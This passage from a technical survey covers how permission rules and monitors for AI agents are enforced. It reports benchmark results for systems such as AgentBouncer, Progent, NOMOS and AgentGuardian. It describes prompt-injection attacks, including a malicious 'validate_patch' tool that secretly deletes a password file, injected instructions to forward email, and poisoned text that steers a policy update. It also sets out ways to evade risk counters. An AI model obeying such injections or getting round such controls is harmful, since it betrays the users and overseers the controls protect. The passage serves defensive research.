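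A second way is to decide whether to allow each system call as it happens. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) does this for coding agents. In one test case, an attacker supplies a tool called `validate_patch`, which checks a code change but also silently deletes a system file holding group passwords. Both the tool call and its output look normal, so a check that examines only those would miss the deletion. AgentBouncer blocks the deletion before the kernel carries it out and lets the rest of the tool's work proceed. A rival monitor that audits events after they occur correctly identified the deletion, but killed the process only after the file was gone.

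Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of reaching them: text injected into the task, a malicious tool, a malicious script already on the machine, and a project whose tests contain the attack. Of the 340 attacks, 99.41% succeeded against an unprotected agent and 10.59% against one with AgentBouncer. Without an attack, the protected and unprotected agents completed about the same share of tasks (72.94% and 71.47%). The defences that examined only the prompt and the tool calls either missed whole classes of attack or refused many harmless calls. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the level at which a defence checks actions, because AgentBouncer also leaves the harder decisions to a language model, which may account for some of its advantage.

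A system call doesn't include the reason it was made. While `npm test` runs, the kernel may receive a request to read the settings file that holds the developer's registry password. The request looks the same whether the package manager needs the password to fetch a library or an injected script is about to steal it. Joos and Pradel recover some of the missing purpose by having the harness announce each tool call before it starts, with the tool's description and the model's last reply, and by supplying the user's task. A language model can weigh this text, but a fixed rule mostly can't. The reply also comes from an agent that may already be following injected instructions.

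A larger action, such as a purchase, can consist of several system calls or web requests, so a rule such as "ask before buying anything" has no single one to match. According to Zhou and Zhang, ceLLMate, a system for browser agents, therefore needs a description of which web requests make up a purchase, and the rule fails wherever that description is wrong.

### Attributes of the user and the resource

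A rule can use attributes, which are facts that appear in neither the command nor the system call, such as the user's role or a file's sensitivity. A rule based on a "secret" label would still protect the developer's passwords if somebody renamed `.env`, as long as the label stayed with the file.

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that checks the tool calls of many agents against rules of this kind. The conditions can refer to the agent's identity, role and trust level, the tool's attributes, the arguments and target address, and the session history. The paper reports no test results. The agent's side supplies the agent's identity, role and trust level, so a rule on those attributes is sound only if the agent can't alter them. Uppala's proxy addresses the same problem with a signed token.

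Even accurate attributes don't show the purpose of a tool call. If an injected instruction causes the developer's own agent to make a call, the agent still runs with her role and on her files, so every attribute is the same as if she had asked for the call herself.

### Sequences of permitted calls

R1 lets the agent read any file in the project, and R5 lets it contact the package registry, where programmers publish libraries as well as download them. An agent that reads an internal configuration file and then uploads its contents to the registry makes two permitted calls. A rule against every upload would stop this leak, but it would also stop the agent from publishing a library when the developer asks for that, and it would miss a secret sent out in the address of a download. A condition on history can instead block web requests only after the agent has read something private:

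```
R6  deny  http_request  if read_file has returned a private file in this session
```

If the first matching rule decides, R6 has to come before R5. R6 also prevents an agent that has read the configuration from downloading a library afterwards. It works only if the history records every read of the file. If a script run by `npm test` reads the file, no `read_file` call appears in the history and R6 never applies.

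A history condition can use the results of earlier calls as well as their order. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, take the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". A list of permitted tools would contain `list_transactions` and `send_money`, and so would let a hijacked agent send any sum to anyone. A fixed condition on the arguments doesn't help either, since nobody knows the recipient or the amount until the agent has read the transactions. In Sapien's language the rule reads roughly:

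```
list_transactions, saved as past
then send_money to a sender in past, for the amount that sender paid
```

The enforcing program tracks the agent's position in the permitted sequence and what earlier calls returned, and denies any call that doesn't continue the sequence. When calls could fit the sequence in more than one way, the program tracks each possibility until a later call rules it out.

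Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controls the agent completely, and tested whether any sequence of calls the policy permits would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of short office and banking tasks, Sapien's policies blocked 93–95% of 949 attacks, while lists of permitted tools blocked 83–87%. On the longer tasks of Toolathlon, where the attacks used tools that the task itself needed, Sapien's policies blocked 64.6% of 212 attacks and the lists blocked 32.4%. The lists ignore arguments as well as history, so the use of history can't account for the whole difference. For Toolathlon, the researchers had to remove a tool that runs arbitrary Python code from every agent and require Sapien to restrict the text of terminal commands, because one call to such a tool can contain an entire harmful sequence.

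### Counters and cooldowns

A simpler kind of history rule counts. Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, specifies an engine that gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100:

score = min(100, action + resource + context + past conduct + repetition)

A read request starts with a score of 0 and a financial transfer with 35. A sensitive resource adds 15, a restricted one adds 45, and a request outside working hours adds 15. For an agent with the standard level of autonomy, the engine allows requests scoring up to 39, refers those scoring 40 to 69 to a person, and denies those scoring 70 or more.

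The repetition term depends on counters. In the current version, the engine adds 20 when an agent makes the same kind of request on the same resource more than ten times in a minute, 15 when it does so at least three times in five minutes, and 15 when it has at least three denials in a day. Three denials within ten minutes also start a cooldown, during which the engine refuses all of the agent's requests. In one demonstration, the cooldown lasted five minutes.

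In the main test, one agent made 500 identical requests for a transfer on a public resource, each scoring 35 on its own. Fernandez ran them through the full engine and through a copy whose counters always read zero.

| Engine | Allowed | Sent to a person | Denied | Refused in cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters at zero | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full engine | 2 | 8 | 3 | 487 |

The third request scored 35 + 15 = 50 and went to a person. The eleventh scored 35 + 15 + 20 = 70 and was the first to be denied, and the cooldown began after the thirteenth. These results all follow from the formula. The requests were identical and carried the same timestamp, so no count expired, and the test doesn't measure how often real attacks involve repetition. The figure of two also depends on the setup, which counted each request before scoring it. In the specified order, scoring first and then counting,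 a third transfer would have run.

Fernandez argues that engines that judge each request separately can't enforce such limits. In a later test, though, Open Policy Agent, a widely used engine of that type, denied requests correctly once the surrounding software supplied the current count. Two simultaneous requests may still both be checked against the old count unless the software checks and updates it in a single step.

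Harmless work can also raise a counter and lead to a denial. In an earlier version, one counter covered everything an agent did, and eleven harmless reads raised the score of an unrelated transfer from 50 to 70, which changed the decision from ask to deny. Counting each combination of agent, action and resource separately brought the score back to 50. The cooldown still applies to the whole agent. In a demonstration with a small open-weight model, injected text led the agent to attempt two forbidden transfers, which the engine denied. The engine then denied a legitimate transfer because it touched the same restricted class of resource, and this third denial locked the agent out. An attacker who can't get a transfer through may therefore still be able to stop the agent from working.

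Counters detect only repetition. The leak through the package registry takes one read and one upload, so no count reaches its threshold, whereas R6 would catch it. An attacker who knows the formula can choose actions that score zero, and Fernandez confirmed that the engine allows twenty out of twenty such requests. An attacker can also get more actions through by using more agents. With the thresholds lowered to two, each agent completed two transfers before the engine intervened, so five agents completed ten.

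A limit on a whole task needs a record that all its agents share. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item and delegates the purchase to two others, each allowed to buy one, so together they could buy two. They recommend that an agent check the limit and reserve the item in one indivisible step before buying it. A retry after a timeout can also buy the item twice. Conventional software prevents this by giving every attempt the same identifier, but an agent may respond to the timeout with a new plan, a different tool or a reworded request, and the shop then cannot recognise the second order as a repeat.

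## Why rules for open-ended requests are hard to list in advance

The developer wrote her five rules for one job, fixing a test. Tomorrow she may ask the same agent to edit the README, install a program or publish a library, and the list will stay the same unless she rewrites it. A fixed list has trouble with such a range of requests, and better rule-writing can't fully remove the trouble. The argument has three premises:

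1. The author fixes the rules before she knows what the user will ask for.
2. Some actions are necessary for one request and harmful during another.
3. The rules can test the action and its circumstances, but not the request.

Some actions are needed for one request and harmful for another, but a list of rules written in advance returns the same decision for both. A rule that denies such an action blocks it when the user needs it, and a rule that allows it permits it when it does harm. A list that covers many such actions will probably make both mistakes.

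Joos and Pradel give the example of `~/.bashrc`, a file of commands that the Bash shell runs when the user opens a terminal. It often sets PATH, the list of folders in which the shell looks for programs. If the developer asks the agent to add a folder to PATH, appending a line to `~/.bashrc` is the normal way to do it. If she asks it to update a README, the agent has no reason to touch the file, and a write there is suspect because the new line will run the next time she opens a terminal. A rule that allows only lines that set PATH would help a little, but whether a particular folder belongs there still depends on what she asked for.

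Payment rules are also hard to list in advance because the recipient may not be known yet, as in the refund example. Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026) note in *MetaPermit* that a rule on the payment tool can't separate a legitimate transfer from a malicious one unless it names every legitimate recipient.

Someone writing rules would not know which plan the agent will choose, even if they knew the request. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that can prepare a report locally or send the records to a hosted service. The second plan needs permission to disclose the records, which permission to read them doesn't include.

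The argument shows that a fixed list must sometimes be wrong, but not that it is wrong often or that the errors are expensive. Suppose that, when the agent attempts some action, the request needs it in a share p of cases and it is harmful in the rest. Let B be the cost of blocking it when needed and H the cost of permitting it when harmful. Then the average cost per attempt is

always deny: p × B

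always allow: (1 − p) × H

A fixed rule works well when p is close to 0 or 1, or when one of the two errors does little harm. If a change to `~/.bashrc` is blocked, the developer loses perhaps a minute adding the line herself, whereas a malicious line could expose every password on her account. She may sensibly deny all changes to that file, even though the rule will sometimes be wrong.

### Counting the combinations

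The table gives the decisions that the developer would want for four actions during four requests.

| Action | Fix the test | Update the README | Add a folder to PATH | Publish the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read source code in `/work/app` | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| Read the browser's saved passwords | deny | deny | deny | deny |
| Append to `~/.bashrc` | deny | deny | allow | deny |
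| Upload to the package registry | deny | deny | deny | allow |

This example has 16 decisions, but a fixed list can give only one per row. That works for the source code and the saved passwords, where the same decision is right for every request. For `~/.bashrc` and the registry, always denying gets two of the eight decisions wrong, and always allowing gets six wrong.

Real agents have many more tools. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, collected 538 tools from 36 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, or about 15 per server. A user who connects four such servers gives her agent about 60 tools. If each tool's arguments fall into five classes that matter for safety, and she makes ten kinds of request, there are

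60 tools × 5 argument classes × 10 purposes = 3,000 combinations

The five and the ten are only illustrative, and the product overstates how much has to be written, because one broad rule can cover hundreds of combinations that call for the same decision. It is harder to find the mixed rows, where the right decision depends on the request. The rule writer has to consider 300 pairs of tool and argument class and, for each, imagine the requests that would change her answer. She could add purpose as a condition, but then she would have to list the purposes too, and as Ma and colleagues point out, no policy would match a request that nobody anticipated.

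Even when someone wants to forbid an effect regardless of the request, it is difficult to list every action that could cause it. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) analysed 1,709 deny lists from GitHub. They found that 69.0–98.6% of the lists, depending on the operation, didn't fully block what they were meant to block, and that completing a list would take 217 more commands on average.

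### An experiment with fixed rules

Joos and Pradel's evaluation of AgentBouncer, the system that decides on individual system calls, includes a test of its fixed rules on their own. The 85 harmful goals covered 17 attack categories, with five variations of each, and included stealing data, altering sensitive files and opening remote access to the machine. The researchers paired each goal with a task from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that asks an agent to fix a real issue from a GitHub project and checks the fix with hidden tests. The attack reached the agent by one of the four routes while it worked on the issue. An attack counted as successful if its effect appeared, such as a changed file or a request that arrived at the researchers' own server. To measure the effect on ordinary work, they also ran the tasks without any attack.

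AgentBouncer normally starts with 60 allow rules for actions such as running system programs and reading shared libraries. It sends most other accesses to a model judge, a language model that decides whether to allow them, and it caches the decisions. In a rules-only test, Joos and Pradel removed the judge and denied every access that no rule allowed. They also tested AgentSpec, which checks each tool call against hand-written rules before the call runs.

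| Defence | Attack success rate | Task success rate without an attack | Harmless tool calls that failed because of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 71.47% | none |
| AgentSpec's hand-written rules | 28.82% | 63.53% | 25.87% |
| AgentBouncer's 60 allow rules, default deny | 0% | 8.24% | 13.91% |
| AgentBouncer with its model judge | 10.59% | 72.94% | 0.25% |

The 60 rules stopped every attack, but with the rules alone the agent completed only 7 of the 85 attack-free tasks, compared with 62 with the full system. Those seven counted as complete only because the scoring accepts a correction that the agent submits without saving it in the project. There was no run in which the agent both saved its correction in the source code and passed the tests.

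AgentSpec's rules blocked actions the agent needed and let some attacks through. One rule refused every command that started Python, which is necessary in some cases and harmful in others. The rule blocked all the attacks that used a malicious script already on the machine and most of those hidden in a project's tests. But coding agents constantly use Python to run tests and small scripts, so the agent had to submit most of its corrections untested.

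Only part of AgentSpec's result supports the argument. Attacks through a malicious tool succeeded 89.41% of the time because the tool call didn't show what the tool would do. With `validate_patch`, which secretly deletes a system file, AgentSpec allowed the malicious call and refused seven harmless ones. A rule that checked only the call would have missed that attack even if its author had known the request in advance.

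AgentSpec would probably stop a smaller share of unfamiliar attacks than it did in these tests, because its rules had been tuned to the same collection of attacks that Joos and Pradel drew on. Joos and Pradel also replaced AgentSpec's questions to the user with refusals so that the tests could run unattended. In ordinary use, some of the harmless calls that failed would have led to a question instead.

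### Would one more rule be enough?

The 60 rules didn't allow the agent to write to the project's files, which every one of these tasks required. The model judge was explicitly told to allow access to files in the project folder. Some of the difference between 8.24% and 72.94% therefore comes from that instruction rather than from any advantage of judgement over rules. One more rule allowing writes in the project might recover much of the loss.

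Joos and Pradel don't report testing that longer list. It would probably still stop most of the attacks, because their main targets lie outside the project and harming them takes further system calls that no rule allows. Most accesses are also uncontroversial enough for rules to decide. With the full system running, the same 60 rules decided 96.69% of the roughly 28,000 system calls in an average task. Joos and Pradel built the list to handle routine accesses and leave the rest to the judge, so the rules-only test doesn't show how well a list designed to work alone would perform.

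The benchmark also can't show how much worse a fixed list performs when requests vary, because all its tasks are of one kind. Fixing an issue in a project hardly ever involves `~/.bashrc`, so always denying writes to that file doesn't block any legitimate work in this experiment. The 60 rules stopped all 20 attacks that wrote malicious code to `~/.bashrc`, while five of them succeeded against the full system because the judge's input showed that the agent was writing to the file but not what it was writing. To measure the conflict between requests, the benchmark would need some tasks that legitimately require a change to `~/.bashrc`.

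Joos and Pradel tested one agent, mini-swe-agent, which does everything through shell commands. The same rules would apply to the system calls of other agents, but an agent that recovers better from refusals might complete more tasks.

For narrow, repeated work, Joos and Pradel accept that a fixed list may be enough. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) includes an example settings file for Claude Code. The file turns on the sandbox and allows all shell commands and all reading and editing of files, except that the agent may not use the web, read the user's private keys or edit `~/.bashrc`. The list can be short because its author knew that the work required neither the web nor a change to the shell's settings. The same file would be a poor choice for an agent whose user might ask it to install a program.

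A list can also use location as a rough substitute for purpose. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found that OpenCode by default allows most actions inside the project and asks before accessing folders outside it. Under that policy, the agent could save its correction without asking but would need the developer's approval before writing to `~/.bashrc`.

### Asking the user

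An ask rule postpones the decision until someone can see the request. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. The practitioners' decisions about permission requests depended on the action's scope and risk, how familiar they were with the agent and where it was running, which a rule can at least partly test. Their decisions also depended on whether the action fitted the task, which a fixed rule can't test. A developer who remembers that she asked for a README edit can reject a change to `~/.bashrc` at once.

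The drawback of asking the user is that she has to answer well. In Yan's experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected every action. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions. The third group chose a standing rule of allow, ask or never for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

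The first three of those categories each contained both actions that the day's tasks required and actions that went beyond them, so a standing "never" would have blocked necessary work and a standing "allow" would have let the agent overstep. Participants set 114 of the group's 140 rules to "ask". They then faced 10.9 questions on average, against 18 for those who approved each action individually, but they didn't reliably save time after counting the time spent setting the rules.

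The group with rules blocked a smaller share of the excessive actions than the people who judged every action (by 20.1 percentage points) and than the model (by 14.5 points). Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules permitted only 15. Approval fatigue, the tendency to approve repeated questions without much thought, doesn't obviously explain this, since the group that answered more questions blocked more. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't identify the cause. It does show that a default of "ask" can leave users making most of the decisions, and that those decisions can still be unreliable.

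### The rules that developers write

Some developers avoid listing commands by writing one very broad allow rule. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, examined 2,660 public repositories that contain configurations for coding agents. In 67 of them (2.5%), the settings approved every shell command or almost any use of a program that can run other code. One such rule, `Bash(python:*)`, approves any Python program. The 67 are 12.6% of the 533 repositories that had settings files or hooks, and the share would be higher among those with an explicit allow list, which the researchers didn't count separately. A broad rule may be deliberate, and a sandbox may limit what it permits. Public repositories also omit the settings developers keep private, so the figures don't show how common broad rules are in daily use.

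Developers also write security rules in plain language, in instruction files that the model reads. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 of these public files for Claude Code and checked whether Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce each security rule. Only about 4–16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how exact the match had to be. For example, a deny rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that command. No control matches "Run npm publish only when cutting a release", because a rule on the command applies whether or not the developer is making a release. The study matched "commit and push only when asked" to an ask rule, which asks the developer every time, even when she has just told the agent to push.

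Some of the unmatched rules don't depend on the purpose of an action. "Never commit secrets", for example, requires checking the content of files, which a separate scanning program could do. Yan's method also found only about two thirds of the security rules in the files. Developers may put rules they can express as patterns in their settings instead of the instruction file, so the 4–16% probably understates the share of their rules that a fixed list could enforce.

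## Rules derived from the task, from written policies or from past runs

To get around the limits of a fixed list, developers can have a language model write the rules once the request arrives, have a model translate an organisation's written policy into rules, or extract rules from recordings of the agent at work. In the four systems below, ordinary software then checks each tool call against the finished rules without consulting a model. The systems get their rules from different sources, so they differ in whose mistakes or malice can end up in the rules.

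### Rules written for each task

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a Google prototype. It gives a language model the user's request, the tools' documentation and some "trusted context", which is information the developer believes attackers can't influence. In the prototype, this includes the date, the user's name, email addresses, and the names of files and folders, but not the contents of emails or files. The model writes a policy that states, for each command, whether it may run, what its arguments must look like, and why. The policy stays fixed for the whole task. If the policy denies a command, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

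In one example, a user called Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. In simplified notation, the model wrote:

```
send_email    allow if  the sender contains "alice"
                   and  the recipient contains "@work.com"
                   and  the subject contains "urgent"
delete_email  never
```

This `send_email` rule is unsuitable for a permanent list because it would block most ordinary email. It has weaknesses even for this task. The agent writes the subject line, so it can include the word "urgent" in any message. The recipient's address only has to contain `@work.com`, not end with it, so some outside addresses would pass. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest replacing such text patterns with simpler conditions, such as "ends with".

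They tested Conseca on 20 hand-written tasks involving files and email, running each task five times.

| Policy | Tasks completed, of 20 | Blocked inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | no |
| Allow everything except deletion | 12.2 | no |
| Deny every change | 0 | yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | yes |

The simple agent completed about two fewer tasks with Conseca, because Conseca denied steps that weren't strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and the agent couldn't find another way. The last column is based on a single planted email, which is too little to estimate an attack success rate. The email contained an instruction to forward messages about security problems to an employee. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in her urgent emails.

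Keeping email contents away from the model that writes the policy protects the model from prompt injection, but also hides information it may need to write the policy. If a user asks the agent to do whatever her manager's email requests, the tools required depend on an email the model doesn't receive. Tsai and Bagdasarian call this a fundamental limitation.

### Changing the rules during the task

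Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change as the agent learns more. A model again writes the initial policy from the request and the list of tools. The rules allow or forbid calls by tool name and arguments. A matching forbid rule overrides any allow rule, and calls that match no rule are denied. After a tool call, a model may propose a new policy that takes the result into account. The new policy takes effect automatically if it only removes permissions, but somebody has to approve it if it adds any.

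In the paper's main example, the user asks the agent to carry out the actions listed in an email headed "TODOs for the week":

1. The initial policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding three tools, which read emails, look up the Slack account and send Slack messages. This widens the policy, so it needs approval.
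3. The lookup returns the user's Slack name, `alice`. The model narrows the messaging rule to `allow send_slack_msg when to = "alice"`, which takes effect without approval.
4. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. If the model is fooled and proposes allowing `send_email`, the approver can refuse. If it isn't fooled, no rule allows the call and the default blocks it.

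To tell narrowing from widening, let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Anything else counts as widening, including swapping one permission for another. Progent checks for widening with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that P′ would allow and P would not. This check is possible because Progent restricts conditions to a small language of comparisons, list membership and text patterns.

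Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the policies. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, which covers ten kinds of agent, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there used attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without a defence.

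These results come from a setting that approves every widening automatically, to simulate a careless user. On AgentDojo, 2.5% of attacks succeeded with the initial policy alone, without any updates. None succeeded when a person reviewed the initial policy and every widening, but the researchers assumed that this person would recognise and reject a malicious address. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so a real user would face few questions. That number was probably kept down because the researchers had allowed non-sensitive read-only tools in advance.

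*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool result may lead Progent's update mechanism to relax its limits. The solver check prevents this only if somebody reviews the proposals to widen permissions. The check also guarantees that a narrowing adds no permissions, but it can't detect whether the remaining ones are the wrong ones. Suppose the approved policy allows Slack messages to anyone, and an attacker controls the text from which the model learns the user's Slack name. An update that restricts messages to the attacker's account counts as a narrowing, so it takes effect without approval.

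A request that leaves out an important detail also weakens the initial policy. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, reran Progent's automatic version on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using a smaller open-weight model as both agent and policy writer. Progent cut the attack success rate from 46.5% to 5.6%, but it also cut task success without an attack from 79.2% to 62.5%. Of the 16 attacks that still succeeded, 12 were in two tasks that asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the account, and the other four were in refunds whose recipient appeared only in the transaction history. A policy written from such a request can't specify the right recipient. Yu and colleagues were comparing Progent with their own system, but this explanation follows from how Progent works.

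### Rules compiled from a written policy

Many organisations already have written instructions that tell staff, for example, when an airline booking can be changed. NOMOS, Yu and colleagues' system, compiles such a document into rules once, and the rules then apply to every request. It also needs a vocabulary of conditions that a person has programmed in advance. The researchers wrote 34 conditions for three kinds of customer service. Each comes with code to evaluate it, a list of the tools that can satisfy it, and the names of the arguments it reads.

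The compiler works in four steps. It splits the document into clauses. A language model then matches each clause to conditions and tools, and repeats this five times because its answers vary. Fixed checks repair or reject faulty candidates. Finally, the compiler keeps the candidates that a majority of the five attempts produced. The sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became:

```
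AIR-AUTO-FBD-03
type       forbidden
tool       update_reservation_flights
condition  cabin_is_basic_economy
```

The compiler checks that the condition is in the vocabulary, that the tool exists and accepts the reservation number the condition needs, and that no other rule contradicts this one. When the agent later tries to change a flight, the software looks up the reservation's cabin in its record of facts. If the cabin is basic economy, the software blocks the call and returns the rule's name and the original sentence. Each decision takes about three microseconds.

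Facts enter the record only from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent can't add an injected claim such as "the user approved this transfer" by repeating it. Each user confirmation covers only one change.

NOMOS has two types of rule. A forbidden rule blocks a call while its condition holds, and a precondition blocks a call until its condition holds. If the relevant fact is missing, a forbidden rule lets the call through and a precondition blocks it, so the compiler gives preconditions priority for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

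#### Defects that an exact enforcer carries out

A person who reads "authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation" understands that looking up the user is part of authentication. The model turned this sentence into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never authenticate anyone or use any tool. The compiler fixed this by exempting those two tools.

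The compiler found defects of five kinds in the model's candidate rules for an airline and a shop:

| Defect | Effect if enforced | Airline, of 79 | Retail, of 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tool that would satisfy the condition | the agent can't proceed | 0 | 4 |
| Requires confirmation for read-only tools | the user must approve a flight-status lookup | 5 | 0 |
| Reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | the tool stays blocked | 8 | 1 |
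| Waits for something that no available tool can do | the tool stays blocked | 5 | 0 |
| Covers all tools and can't be narrowed | the rule reaches tools that the clause never mentions | 11 | 2 |

After these checks, the vote and the merging of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate test without any checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A larger commercial model also produced two of these kinds of defects, so a better model doesn't remove the need for checks.

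These defects block too much, so somebody would soon notice them. But a mismatched argument name can also make a rule block nothing. In the version of NOMOS for AgentDojo, one condition read the argument `recipient`, but the email tool in two of the test suites names it `recipients`. The condition never held, so the rule against unknown recipients let every email through. On the Slack tasks, 15 of 105 attacks succeeded through rules with this fault, and none did after Yu and colleagues added a check for it.

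A rule can pass every such check and still misstate the policy. A telecoms policy required staff to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model wrote a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when they are needed. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rules over recorded runs of an agent without NOMOS. In successful runs, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. NOMOS flags a rule for review if the rule would have refused at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful runs.

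This test misses errors that affect fewer calls. The airline rule above also blocks customers from upgrading their cabin on the same flights, which the airline's policy permits even for basic economy. The replay hadn't flagged this rule, but an audit of a sample of refusals found four wrong ones that it had caused.

#### Results for the compiled rules

Yu and colleagues tested the airline and retail rules on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. They counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, so that the rules being tested did not also define what counted as a violation.

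| Measure | Airline, without and with NOMOS | Retail, without and with NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that violated the policy | 66.3%, 2.6% | 30.8%, 6.9% |
| Changes made | 353, 116 | 611, 582 |
| Task success rate | 39.2%, 47.6% | 52.4%, 50.2% |

Neither difference in the task success rate is statistically significant. NOMOS did make the airline agent more consistent, significantly raising its estimated chance of succeeding three times out of three from 23.0% to 37.0%. If the confirmation rule is read as letting a single "yes" cover several announced changes, the violation rates without NOMOS fall to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for retail, but NOMOS still clearly reduces violations. The counts also omit violations of any clause that the hand-written set doesn't cover.

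AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each of its four suites. Much of the text restricts the agent to recipients, channels, files and addresses that the user named, with an exception for payees in the bank account's history.

| Suite | Attack success rate, without and with NOMOS | Task success rate without an attack, without and with NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
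| Banking | 46.5%, 0% | 79.2%, 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5%, 0% | 90.5%, 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0%, 3.6% | 75.0%, 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3%, 0% | 87.5%, 65.0% |

Task completion suffers most where legitimate tasks require the agent to act on names and addresses that it finds by reading. Such tasks are so common in the Slack suite that the agent with NOMOS fails most tasks there. Injected text also had some effect even where the attack success rate was zero. In 8 of 288 banking runs, the agent responded to an injected payment instruction by paying somebody already in the account's history. The policy allows such payments, and the benchmark doesn't count them as successful attacks because the money didn't reach the attacker.

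### Rules learned from recorded runs

Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuardian*, derive rules from what an agent has already done. During a trial period, people use the agent normally while software records its tool calls, their arguments and their order. AgentGuardian builds a graph of the recorded sequences, in which an arrow from one tool to another means that the second directly followed the first in at least one run. It then converts each call into a list of 150 numbers, groups similar calls, and derives a text pattern and a set of numerical limits for each group. A language model merges overlapping patterns. A later call is allowed when

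(its place in the sequence appears in the graph) ∧ (R₁ ∨ R₂ ∨ … ∨ Rₖ)

where each R is the rule for one group and holds if the arguments match its pattern and the numbers fall within its limits.

One published rule governs how an agent that researches topics may read files. Its main parts are:

```
hours         07:33:09 to 20:25:33
input text    at most 9,318 tokens
file_path     \./(Cars/[^\s]*|AI/ai\-[^\s]*\-2025|[^\s]*)\.txt
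```

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The permitted hours come from the earliest and latest recorded calls, so the agent can't read a file at 8:30 in the evening. Abaev and colleagues describe the path pattern as limiting the agent to text files in the `Cars` and `AI` folders. But the printed pattern has three alternatives, and the last, `[^\s]*`, matches any text without spaces. The rule therefore allows `.txt` files in other folders, and the two narrower alternatives have no effect, like a shadowed rule in a list.

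The researchers tested AgentGuardian on two applications, one that researches topics and one that handles computer support. For each, they used 60 ordinary requests to learn the rules, then tested the rules on 40 other ordinary requests and 10 misleading ones. AgentGuardian caught 18 of the 20 misleading requests. With so few misleading requests, a 95% confidence interval for the share it would miss runs from about 1% to 32%. Several of the published examples are easy to detect, such as an email address with two @ signs, and none shows an attacker imitating recorded behaviour.

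AgentGuardian wrongly rejected 8 of the 80 ordinary requests. Four had unusually long inputs or processing times, even though the test tolerated values up to twice the learned limit. The other four followed a legitimate sequence of steps that didn't appear in the recordings. In six other runs, the agent's model made a mistake, such as inventing a file name, and AgentGuardian flagged the result.

AgentGuardian therefore treats a legitimate action that is absent from the recordings like an attack. It raises an alert and reports the violation to the agent's model, and in serious cases it may stop the agent. If the developer's agent had spent the trial period fixing tests, it could not publish a library the first time she asked. Administrators can add recordings later. They can also exclude rare inputs to keep out suspicious ones, but this removes unusual legitimate actions too.

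More recordings can make AgentGuardian's rules stricter. Its pattern for a tool that writes files accepted any text when derived from 10 recorded requests, but was much narrower when derived from 60. AgentGuardian therefore needs enough data to allow unusual legitimate actions and to block harmful ones. Abaev and colleagues acknowledge that even then, patterns can't reliably distinguish harmless from malicious instructions in free text.

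### Who or what must be trusted

| System | Must be trusted | A need that appears midway through a task |
|---|---|---|
| Conseca | the developer's choice of trusted context, and the model that writes the policy | denied unless the policy already covers it |
| Progent | the user's request, the model that writes the initial policy, and whoever approves changes | allowed if the approver agrees |
| NOMOS | the authors of the written policy and of the vocabulary, and the facts in tool results | judged by the same fixed rules as any other call |
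| AgentGuardian | everyone who influenced the agent during the recordings | denied unless it resembles recorded behaviour |

Conseca and Progent use a model to write a policy for every new request, and usually nobody reads the policy before it takes effect. If the model misunderstands the request, the error affects one task. An error in NOMOS affects every task until somebody corrects it, but there are only about ten rules, each includes the sentence it came from, and an organisation can review them before use. The main danger with AgentGuardian is an attack during the trial period. If injected text made the agent send files to an outside address while the software was recording, the learned rules could permit the same thing later. Abaev and colleagues assume that this does not happen.

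One of AgentDojo's banking tasks shows how differently these systems handle information that the agent finds only after it starts work. The user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the account number appears only in that file. An attacker who can alter the file can replace the number.

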